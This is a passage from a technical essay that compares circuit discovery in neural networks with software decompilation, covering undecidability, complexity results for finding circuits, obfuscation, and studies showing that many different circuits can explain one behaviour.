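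A network's behaviour is also graded. In the warehouse function, `jle` either jumps or doesn't, whereas many components of a network may each push the answer slightly one way or the other. Suppose that "Anna" leads "Paul" by 3, and that five heads contribute 0.4 each to the lead while fifty others contribute 0.02 each. A search that discards every head with an effect below 0.05 keeps only the five large ones and loses a third of the lead, even though each head it dropped had little effect. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of the lead a circuit must reproduce. But graded numbers can still implement a sharp rule. One of Huang and colleagues' models checks nested brackets by comparing the proportions of opening and closing ones, and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

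### What makes networks easier

Researchers with a model's weights can read and change every value inside it. A debugger gives similar access to a running program, but programs are more fragile. If an analyst overwrites `rdi` in the warehouse function with a value from another run, the function may try to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and crash. A network still produces an output when one of its signals changes, so an algorithm can patch thousands of edges without supervision.

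An ordinary binary has no equivalent of gradients, so software analysts have no shortcut like edge attribution patching (EAP). Experiments on networks are also easier to repeat. A program's behavior may depend on the time, a message from another computer, or the order in which its threads run, whereas a network's scores depend only on its parameters and the prompt, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

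Researchers can change how they train a network to make it easier to understand, whereas someone analysing malware can't ask its author to recompile it with the names left in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced the vast majority of a transformer's weights to be zero. The circuits for their test tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. But sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They would also like to use sparse models to help explain existing dense ones.

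Olah suggested in his essay that if every feature had a clear meaning, people could read each parameter separately as a connection between two features. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this idea on sparse models. It looks for an explanation of each weight without first choosing a behaviour to explain, whereas circuit discovery always starts from a chosen behaviour.

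If people can make networks more understandable, they might do better to design understandable systems from the start. Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, compares this choice to wanting safe transport and having a broken car and a healthy elephant. One can repair the car, or study the elephant until its behaviour becomes predictable. Krueger argues that if simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, building with them deliberately may be easier than extracting them from a trained network.

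Krueger's post *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)* contrasts engineering, which tries to make understandable systems more capable, with reverse engineering, which tries to make capable systems understandable. Krueger thinks engineering is better for safety and reverse engineering for competitiveness, and that people could work from both ends. Reverse engineering might have an advantage if recognising a good explanation is easier than designing a good system, but only if researchers can reliably tell when an explanation is right. One commenter replied that even a well-documented program can have bugs and interactions its engineers never intended, so engineered systems would need some reverse engineering too.

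### Where a network enters the decompiler's pipeline

Yona's advice concerns what human analysts do, but they start with a lot of help from software. Florian Magin, a security researcher who has worked on automated reverse engineering, argues in comments on Nanda's notes, collected in *All of Florian Magin's Comments + Replies*, that manual analysis is feasible today because decades of work have gone into tools such as Ghidra and Binary Ninja. These tools may spend hours processing a large binary before an analyst reads anything.

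Magin suggests that a network drawn as a graph may correspond to a middle stage of this process. If so, the earlier stages would be of little use for networks, but the later ones might carry over. At this point, a decompiler looks for groups of operations that it can replace with a single higher-level one. For example, a complicated run of instructions may be an optimised version of `strcpy`, the standard C function for copying text. Magin warns that this may be harder in networks. Compilers often save space by keeping one copy of a function and calling it from many places, but a network probably won't reuse its parts so neatly.

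Huang and colleagues' method includes a step of this kind. It replaces parts of the program with simple operations from a library, such as "find an earlier position with the same token", where this preserves the model's answers. In a model that copies strings without repeated tokens, the method automatically found an induction head, a pattern already known from language models. The model uses it to find where the current token occurred before and output the token that followed. This supports Magin's suggestion, though so far only in small models trained on one task.

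The earlier stages do matter when a network is available only as an executable. Companies sometimes compile networks into machine code to make them run faster. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a decompiler for these files called BTD. A neural model first identifies which mathematical operation each function performs. BTD then runs the executable and connects the operations by noting where each one writes its results and which one reads them. Finally, it uses symbolic execution, which treats values as unknowns, to work out an operation's formula.

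The formula reveals the network's dimensions. In one example, a small grid of weights slides over an image, and the formula for one output reads inputs at 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the first. Each number occupies 4 bytes, so the operation reads two adjacent numbers, skips one, and reads two more. The grid must be two by two and each row of the image three numbers long.

BTD recovered correct specifications from 59 of 65 executables, and experienced users could quickly fix three of the others. When recompiled, nearly all the rebuilt networks behaved like the originals on the test inputs. Ordinary decompilers often fail to produce code that compiles. BTD's task is easier because networks use a limited set of operations with strict mathematical definitions, and optimisation changes the instructions but not the mathematics. Coverage is also easier, because a single meaningless image makes the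 program run all the relevant code.

For the image classifier VGG16, BTD recovers a plan of 41 operations with about 138 million parameters. Anyone who downloads GPT-2 already has this kind of information about it. The plan and parameters don't explain how VGG16 recognises a dog, just as GPT-2's weights don't explain how it chooses "Anna". Circuit discovery starts from this information, so BTD's success is no evidence that circuits will be easy to recover.

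### Which lessons carry over

A neural network running on a computer is itself a program, so a proof about a class of programs covers any network in that class. But not every network meets the conditions of a given proof. Liu and colleagues call software decompilation fundamentally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Such theorems usually concern programs that might run forever, whereas GPT-2 performs a limited number of steps to score the next word. Proofs about how much computation it takes to check a huge but finite number of inputs are more relevant.

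Other lessons carry over because the same mechanism operates in both software and networks. Howard misses data structures in code that never runs, and activation patching has the same limitation, because both gather evidence only from inputs that someone chose. A lesson belongs in this group if the cause of the result in software is also present in networks. DIRTY's success at predicting variable names does not belong, because it relies on programmers' habits and nobody named the variables in GPT-2.

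The remaining lessons can suggest what to try, as Magin's pipeline does, but evidence that an approach works has to come from networks. People eventually understood large operating systems, but programmers had organised those systems for other programmers to read, so this doesn't show that people will understand large networks. The four decades between Halstead's decompiler and Hex-Rays also don't indicate how long circuit research will take.

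## What no algorithm can guarantee

The theorems that limit decompilers go back to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that has run for a year might still stop later.

### Rice's theorem

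In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything else a program does. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour and not on how it is written. Returning 0 on every input is a semantic property, but containing an `if` statement is not. The theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it has that property.

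The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether program `a` stops on input `i`, someone could write a new program `t`:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n * n
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` squares its input. If `a` never stops, `t` never reaches its last line and returns nothing. The tool's verdict on `t` would therefore reveal whether `a` stops, without anyone having to run either program. No algorithm can do that for every `a` and `i`, so the tool can't exist. The argument works for other semantic properties with a different last line. (If a program that never returns already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

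Behaving exactly like some given program is also a semantic property, so no tool can check every decompiled program against its binary. Some checkers avoid the problem by accepting only restricted kinds of program.

### Telling code from data

*An approach to the problem of detranslation of computer programs* (Horspool and Marovac, 1980) showed that disassembly runs into the same obstacle. Instructions and data look alike in memory. *XDA* (2020), a paper on a machine-learning disassembler, points out that in the worst case the only difference is that the program can reach the code bytes when it runs.

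A binary might run program `a` on input `i` and then jump to the four bytes `48 01 D8 C3`. An Intel processor would execute these bytes as an addition followed by a return, but they could equally be the number 3,285,713,224 in a table. If nothing else in the binary jumps to them, they are code exactly when `a` halts on `i`. A disassembler that labelled them correctly for every `a` and `i` would solve the halting problem.

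In *A Methodology for Decompilation*, Cifuentes and Gough (1993) accepted that no decompiler could work on every program. They argued that one was still worth building because it could recover the source of some programs completely and reveal something about the algorithms in the rest.

### Three ways to handle one jump

An analysis can still be right about many programs, but on some it must include behaviour that can't happen, miss behaviour that can, or fail to give an answer. For example, the instruction `jmp [table + rax*8]` looks up its destination in a table. Suppose `rax` is always 0, 1 or 2 at this point, and is 2 only when the disk is full, but the tool can't determine this.

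The tool could over-approximate by treating the next 40 entries as possible destinations. This covers the three real ones, but the other 37 may be data, which the decompiler would print as meaningless code. It could under-approximate by listing only the destinations that occurred in test runs. Those would all be real, but they would probably not include the code that handles a full disk. Or it could leave the jump unresolved, much as Halstead's first decompiler did when it flagged ambiguous code and copied the assembly into its output.

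The right kind of approximation depends on the task. Someone who wants to prove that a program never deletes a file needs an over-approximation, because a missed path could contain the deletion. Someone looking for bugs may prefer an under-approximation, which raises fewer false alarms. Activation patching is closer to an under-approximation because it covers only the chosen prompts.

Practical disassemblers often give no such assurance in either direction. *SoK* (2020), a large evaluation of open-source disassemblers, found that they rely widely on heuristics. In an example from *XDA* using code from the text editor Vim, the disassembler objdump decoded a jump table as instructions, and Ghidra missed a whole function. XDA got both right, but it can't guarantee the same on the next binary. Schwarz, Debray and Andrews warn that disassemblers can produce wrong instructions without any sign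 of an error. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) observes that good scores on programs with known source code don't rule this out, because an analyst with a closed-source binary has nothing to compare the output with.

*Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) cites Rice's theorem as a reason why understanding binaries will probably always need people. People do help with ambiguous cases, but the theorem doesn't give them an advantage, because an analyst who followed a fixed procedure would also fail on some programs. A more direct remedy is to supply the missing information. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (2026) proposes adding it to binaries during compilation, though malware writers are unlikely to do this.

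### When everything is finite

None of these proofs applies directly to GPT-2, whose computation always ends. Since it also accepts at most 1,024 tokens and stores its numbers with limited precision, every question about its behaviour is decidable, because an algorithm could run the model on all possible prompts and look at the results. (A system that lets a model write and reread unlimited notes could bring undecidability back.)

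*Re: Decompilers*, a 1993 forum post, makes a similar objection, arguing that the halting problem has no bearing on indirect jumps because real processors have finite address spaces. The objection is correct in principle, because a machine with finite memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. But the Intel 8080, an early microprocessor, can address 65,536 bytes. That much memory has $2^{524288}$ possible states, a number with about 158,000 digits, so no one could wait for the machine to repeat one.

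Computing time is the obstacle for networks as well. At a trillion prompts a second, running GPT-2 on all $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token prompts would take $10^{82}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. But a large number of cases doesn't prove that a problem is hard. A navigation app quickly finds the shortest route between two cities, even though there are enormously many routes. The question for circuit discovery is whether a similarly fast method exists.

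### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answered this question for many versions of the circuit discovery problem. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a separate part, and required a circuit to reproduce the network's yes-or-no answer exactly.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution that would make the answer yes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

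A famous NP-complete problem is to find, among people some of whom know each other, a group of $k$ who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues turned this into a circuit problem by building a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. A neuron for each person, which copies the input.
3. A neuron for each acquaintance, which comes on only if the neurons for both people are on.
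4. One output neuron, which comes on only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ acquaintance neurons are on.

Suppose $k = 3$ and the full network's output is on. The smallest circuit that could keep it on has eight neurons: three acquaintance neurons, the three person neurons they depend on, the input and the output. Such a circuit exists only if the three people all know each other, since three acquaintance neurons involving more than three people would depend on more person neurons. An efficient algorithm for finding small circuits could therefore find groups of mutual acquaintances efficiently, and so solve every problem in NP efficiently.

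The table lists the main results. "Given inputs" means that the circuit only has to work on inputs the user supplies.

| What the user wants | Given inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the answer by itself | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
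| A few neurons that change the answer when held at a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that transfer the answer from another input when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | efficient | open |
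| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | efficient | open |
| A patched circuit with one neuron known to be essential | efficient | open |

#P problems ask for the number of solutions, and in coNP problems it is a "no" that has an easy check, such as a set of neurons whose loss changes the answer. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a circuit that works on all inputs?" For these, even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, because one bad input among all the possible ones is enough to disqualify it.

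Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard for sufficient circuits, removal, fixed values, patching and the sets that meet every sufficient circuit. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within every percentage margin a user might set. This holds even for algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally. It is still unknown whether the robustness question in the seventh row has a good approximation.

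Looking only for small circuits in simple networks doesn't help either. Finding small circuits is already hard in the acquaintance network, which has four layers, a single input and connections of strength 1. If circuits are limited to ten neurons, a user could in principle try every set, but a network of 10,000 neurons has nearly $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets of ten. Adolfi and colleagues showed that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can confine the explosive growth in running time to the circuit's size and still scale well with the size of the network.

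Robustness is more manageable. If the user suspects 20 particular neurons, there are only about a million combinations of them to remove, however large the rest of the network is. Testing those removals on every possible input also requires the network to have few inputs.

The efficient search for a circuit with one essential neuron starts by putting all the neurons in some order, perhaps by their gradient scores. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed in that order, at some point removing one more spoils the answer. To find such a point, the search first tests the network with half of the neurons removed. If the answer is still right, the next test removes more neurons, and otherwise it removes fewer. For 10,000 neurons, this repeated halving takes about 14 tests. Adolfi and colleagues call the resulting circuit quasi-minimal, because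 the user knows that one neuron is essential but not whether the others are.

They think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems. It also never reconsiders an edge, so it can keep one that later removals have made unnecessary. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can find a circuit, of any size, from which nothing more can be removed.

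All the hardness results depend on unproved conjectures. NP-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm only if P differs from NP, as most complexity theorists believe. The results about small parameters need a stronger assumption, and so does the claim that circuits sufficient for every input are harder to find than circuits sufficient for given inputs. Rice's theorem and the efficient algorithms in the table need no such assumption.

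### Programs that resist analysis

People sometimes make programs hard to analyse on purpose. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues asked whether a tool could scramble any program so well that an efficient analyst could learn no more from its code than from running it. They proved that no tool can do this for every program.

The proof in "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" uses two programs that share a long secret password. The first returns a secret reply when given the password and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input and checks whether that program gives the secret reply to the password. An analyst who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed the first to the second and get a "yes", or a "no" if the first has been replaced by a program that always returns 0. Someone who could only run the programs on chosen inputs would almost certainly never guess the password,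 so they couldn't tell the two cases apart.

So some programs always reveal some information, but the theorem doesn't imply that an analyst can recover any particular secret. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that are the same size and always behave alike. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based one on well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If a developer applied this kind of obfuscation to the warehouse function, an analyst could still compute stock values but couldn't tell whether the original loop used a counter or a pointer, as long as the two versions were the same size.

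These constructions have been far too slow for ordinary software, and malware authors use simpler methods. A packer, for example, disguises a stored program and restores it when it runs, so an analyst may be able to wait for the program to unpack. Cryptographic methods can also hide behaviour in a neural network's weights from any efficient inspection.

### Hard problems that people solve every day

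A critic could object that worst-case theorems reveal little about the networks people use, because nobody would train the acquaintance network and few developers encrypt their weights. The best evidence for this objection is SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from tasks such as checking chip designs. They succeed by exploiting structure in these formulas, and they can still fail on specially constructed formulas with a few hundred variables.

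Decompilers support the objection too. Telling code from data is undecidable, but compilers produce jump tables in a few standard ways, so a tool that recognises them can resolve many indirect jumps. An impossibility theorem is therefore a poor reason to abandon circuit discovery. Adolfi and colleagues agree that their results should not paralyse the field, and note that every NP-complete problem in their table can be translated into SAT. However, a formula that described even one run of GPT-2 would be very large.

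Whether trained networks have helpful structure is a question for experiments. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it, because discovery methods often return unfaithful circuits and their results vary widely between tasks. But bad gradient estimates or badly chosen prompts could cause the same failures even if the underlying problem were easy. However, ACDC recovered known edges in the circuit for completing years, which shows that a simple search can do well on at least one behaviour.

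Another advantage of SAT solvers is that anyone can quickly check a solution by putting its values into the formula. A researcher can check a circuit on the prompts in a test set, but has no such quick check for all possible prompts. A circuit search might therefore work as well on its test prompts as a SAT solver does on formulas, and still return a circuit that is wrong on other prompts without anyone noticing.

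Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make searches easier. If a network has many circuits that can each produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. But Adolfi and colleagues note that those circuits may then be competing explanations of the behaviour, so finding one doesn't show that it is the right one.

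## Why there is no single correct reconstruction

Source code isn't unique either. The programmer of the warehouse function could have written its loop in either of these ways:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total += items[i].quantity * items[i].price;
```

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < count) {
    total += items[i].quantity * items[i].price;
    i++;
}
```

An optimising compiler normally produces the same instructions from two equivalent loops, such as a `for` loop and a `while` loop, because it reduces every loop to tests and jumps early on. For a compiler $K$ with fixed settings, the programs that compile to a binary $b$ form an equivalence class, $\{s : K(s) = b\}$. This class is infinite, since a programmer can always rename a variable or add a comment. A decompiler returns one program, often from outside this class, that compiles to different instructions but behaves the same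 way on every permitted input. Shimane and colleagues describe decompilation as rebuilding a program from the information that remains, which generally doesn't recover the unique original.

### What the binary leaves open

We can determine the function's behaviour from the warehouse binary, but we can only infer a probable record structure. The names and the programmer's intent are gone, so `price` could just as well have been `weight`.

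Shimane and colleagues' counts of original studies show where researchers have turned to machine learning:

| What the studies recover | Conventional analysis | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-independent instructions | 58 | 3 |
| Control structure | 28 | 1 |
| Types | 29 | 16 |
| Records and classes | 21 | 5 |
| Names | 11 | 31 |
| More readable or compilable output | 11 | 18 |

The processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, so there is little for a model to learn. There is no rule for choosing between the names `price` and `weight`, but a model such as DIRTY can estimate which is more likely. The jumps can also fit more than one control structure, as the two loops show, but any version that fits them is correct, so decompiler writers can choose one by convention.

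### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Choosing between two circuits matters more than choosing between the two loops, because the loops describe the same instructions, whereas the circuits are different parts of a network and may be competing explanations of its behaviour.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely under the assumptions made. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed.

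Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. These can describe different algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network, including perfect matches for both. In each match, changing the neurons altered the output just as the algorithm predicted.

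The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, which is some reason for hope about language models, since they learn many tasks. XOR is also an unusually easy test for a candidate circuit to pass, because it has only four combinations of inputs. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

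### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. The researchers drew the words of each prompt from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times on each model for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

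They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. In the largest model, circuits from different bands averaged 0.37, so two circuits of equal size would share just over half their edges. Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike, averaging 0.39. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher with only these results might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

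To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, then added those it had selected in only one. Specialised edges should mainly improve accuracy on words from their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

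The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges found in all five did much worse, recovering only 14% in the largest model. This can happen when routes are interchangeable. If a behaviour needs edge A and either B or C, some runs will return A and B and others A and C. The only edge they all share is A, which isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

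Repeating the search on the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own. In a separate experiment on the full models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last word with the state from a second prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

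A method that never detected differences would have given similar results, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models that researchers trained to have them.

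A second set of 75 circuits, for choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, again differed in structure but transferred well between word-frequency bands. This time, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Both tasks used the same model family and varied only word frequency. The circuits did not distinguish between word positions, so the experiment could miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions. The experiment also does not show whether the models contain several independent routes or ACDC selects different parts of one redundant mechanism.

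### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differ from one another. They trained masks over the edges of GPT-2 small, set everything outside the circuit to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On the IOI task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Over 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 of these appeared in every run.

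Those 11 edges alone still produced the right name over 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7% of the time. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these three are not an essential core, because removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model does depend on them jointly. When all three were excluded, the search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it found one for each of the two orders in which the names can first appear.

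They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each of 30 edges adds a fixed amount to the score. The edges have about a billion subsets. If every subset's total lies between −10 and 10, an interval of width 0.001 contains more than 50,000 subsets on average. Many circuits must therefore have nearly equal scores, and a small difference won't change the prediction if the right answer leads by a clear margin. Real edges interact, so the proof requires their effects to be approximately additive.

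The number of acceptable circuits also depends on the criterion. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when a circuit only had to predict the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. This may explain part of the contrast with the Pythia circuits, since ACDC also compares the whole output. A circuit that works with the rest of the network switched off isn't necessarily used by the intact network. The search had thousands of edges to choose from and may have assembled a new route to the right name.

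### Noise, phrasing and real alternatives

Circuits can also vary because the search used too few prompts or made poor estimates. More data or a better method would reduce this variation, but true non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation by bootstrapping. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement, then ran the search on each version. The average Jaccard index was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average reaches 0.8.

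Some of the noise comes from the prompts. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Changing the settings also had a large effect, and some pairs of circuits in a one-billion-parameter Llama model had almost no edges in common. But on IOI, these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. Such results show that the search is unreliable, but they don't show that the model has many good circuits. Méloux and colleagues themselves warn that instability doesn't prove non-uniqueness.

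Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better estimate can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the component's signal $a$ moves in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

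Suppose the signal stays at 0 during the first of two steps, where the gradient is 5, and rises to 4 during the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives $4 \times (5+1)/2 = 12$. CEAP gives $5 \times 0 + 1 \times 4 = 4$, which is the actual change if the gradient stays at 1 while the signal rises. When Wu and colleagues resampled the prompts, circuits from CEAP were often more stable than those from EAP-IG, and otherwise about as stable.

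Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a noun–verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. The Pythia results are a reason for caution about this conclusion, because low overlap doesn't establish that circuits differ in function. Nor does high overlap establish a shared mechanism, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between addition and unrelated science questions.

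If Wu and colleagues are right, some apparent non-uniqueness comes from treating several mechanisms as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that most discovery methods average the scores over all the prompts and return a single circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. These methods therefore can't reveal that a task involves several mechanisms.

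### Reporting the class or choosing a member

Researchers can treat a circuit as one representative of a class and describe that class. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) instead varies the pruning thresholds for a single graph of learned features and records the fraction of settings under which each edge survives. Edges that survive under every setting form the core, those that survive under at least half but not all are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

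On two models with one to two billion parameters, the core was about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined. Patching the core's features had 57% of the effect of patching all the features in those graphs, compared with 20% for the same number of random features. However, the fraction of settings in which an edge survives depends on which thresholds the user tries, and a low fraction doesn't show that the edge is useless. If a model has three interchangeable routes and each setting keeps only one, an edge on any of them may survive in only a third of the settings.

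*Certified Circuits* (2026) varies the data instead. It repeats the search with random examples deleted and keeps only components whose selection provably wouldn't change after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This protects against chance effects of sampling, but if several circuits are equally good, the search could still return the same one every time.

The alternative is to add criteria until only one circuit qualifies. Méloux and colleagues found that size couldn't single out one explanation in their small networks. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those of the parts it leaves out. That would exclude more candidates, though they doubt that it's always possible to find a unique explanation.

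Decompilation mostly took the first course. A decompiler prints one version of a function, which its developers try to make readable, and doesn't list or describe the others. Matching decompilation also requires the code to compile back to exactly the original instructions, but both warehouse loops would meet that requirement. The analyst loses little from this arbitrary choice because the two loops agree on every input. Circuit researchers, however, usually know only that their circuits agree on the prompts they tested.

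### When the choice of circuit matters

Any faithful circuit is good enough for predicting what a model will do on prompts like those in the test set. An explanation of the model's method is also reliable if the alternative circuits share a mechanism, as the Pythia circuits seem to, but not if they imply different algorithms, as in the XOR network. Comparisons between models or kinds of input are riskier, because circuits from two discovery runs on the same data can differ almost as much as circuits from runs on different data.

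Disabling one circuit can be enough to remove a behaviour, even when a second circuit has been found for it. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either of their two IOI circuits from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, although nearly all of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Their search had favoured circuits whose removal would have this effect, however, so the model may compensate more easily for the loss of other circuits. Changing a behaviour can also go wrong on new wording. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

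Non-uniqueness most weakens claims that a model doesn't use a particular component. Suppose an auditor finds a faithful circuit for a model's hiring recommendations that omits an attention head that responds to the applicant's gender. Another equally faithful circuit might include that head. To rule out that the model uses the head, the auditor would have to ablate it, both alone and together with any components that could do the same job.

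## Finding the right units of description

The auditor's test assumes that an attention head is a sensible unit to remove. If the same head also tracks the grammar of the sentence, removing it could change the hiring recommendations by disrupting either role. Decompilers must also choose their units at the start, when they divide bytes into the instructions, functions and variables that every later stage works on.

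### Boundaries in binaries

*An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries* (Andriesse, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested nine disassemblers on 981 binaries from ordinary compilers. The table gives results on stripped binaries for IDA Pro, a commercial tool that performed best overall. Each figure is the lowest of the averages for the compilers and optimisation settings tested.

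| What IDA Pro had to recover | Lowest average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 96% |
| Straight runs of instructions | 98% |
| Where each function starts | 62% |
| Number of arguments, 32-bit programs | 36% |
| Number of arguments, 64-bit programs | 0.4% |

Most of the instructions that IDA Pro missed were padding, so missing them does no harm. A much simpler method, decoding the bytes in order from beginning to end, found every instruction in programs from two of the three compilers, because those compilers keep data out of the code. *SoK*, which tested 3,788 binaries, found that this result overstated the method's accuracy, since the 2016 benchmark left out many programs that mix data with code. In OpenSSL, whose hand-written assembly contains a lot of data, about 15% of the instructions that objdump reported weren't real.

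Function starts are harder to find because the processor doesn't need them to be marked. A direct call reveals where a function starts, but programs reach many functions only through a pointer or a jump from the end of another function. The web server nginx uses pointers heavily, and IDA Pro found only 59% of the functions in one 64-bit version. Optimisation also hides function starts. Even the best tools in 2016 found about 99% of them in unoptimised programs but repeatedly dropped to 82% at the highest setting. In the later tests, Binary Ninja averaged over 97%, but four open-source tools found less than 80%.

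When a tool misses a function, it often misses the code inside it too. On optimised Linux programs, Ghidra found 48% of functions and 81% of instructions when it ignored the tables that compilers leave in a binary for handling errors. With the tables, it found 88% of functions and 95% of instructions. Machine learning helps only if the training programs resemble the target. ByteWeight, which learns to recognise the beginnings of functions, found 96% of functions after training on the benchmark's own programs. BAP, a tool that runs ByteWeight with ready-made patterns, found 58%. *Disa* (2025) likewise cites an evaluation in which learned function finders did not reliably beat hand-written rules.

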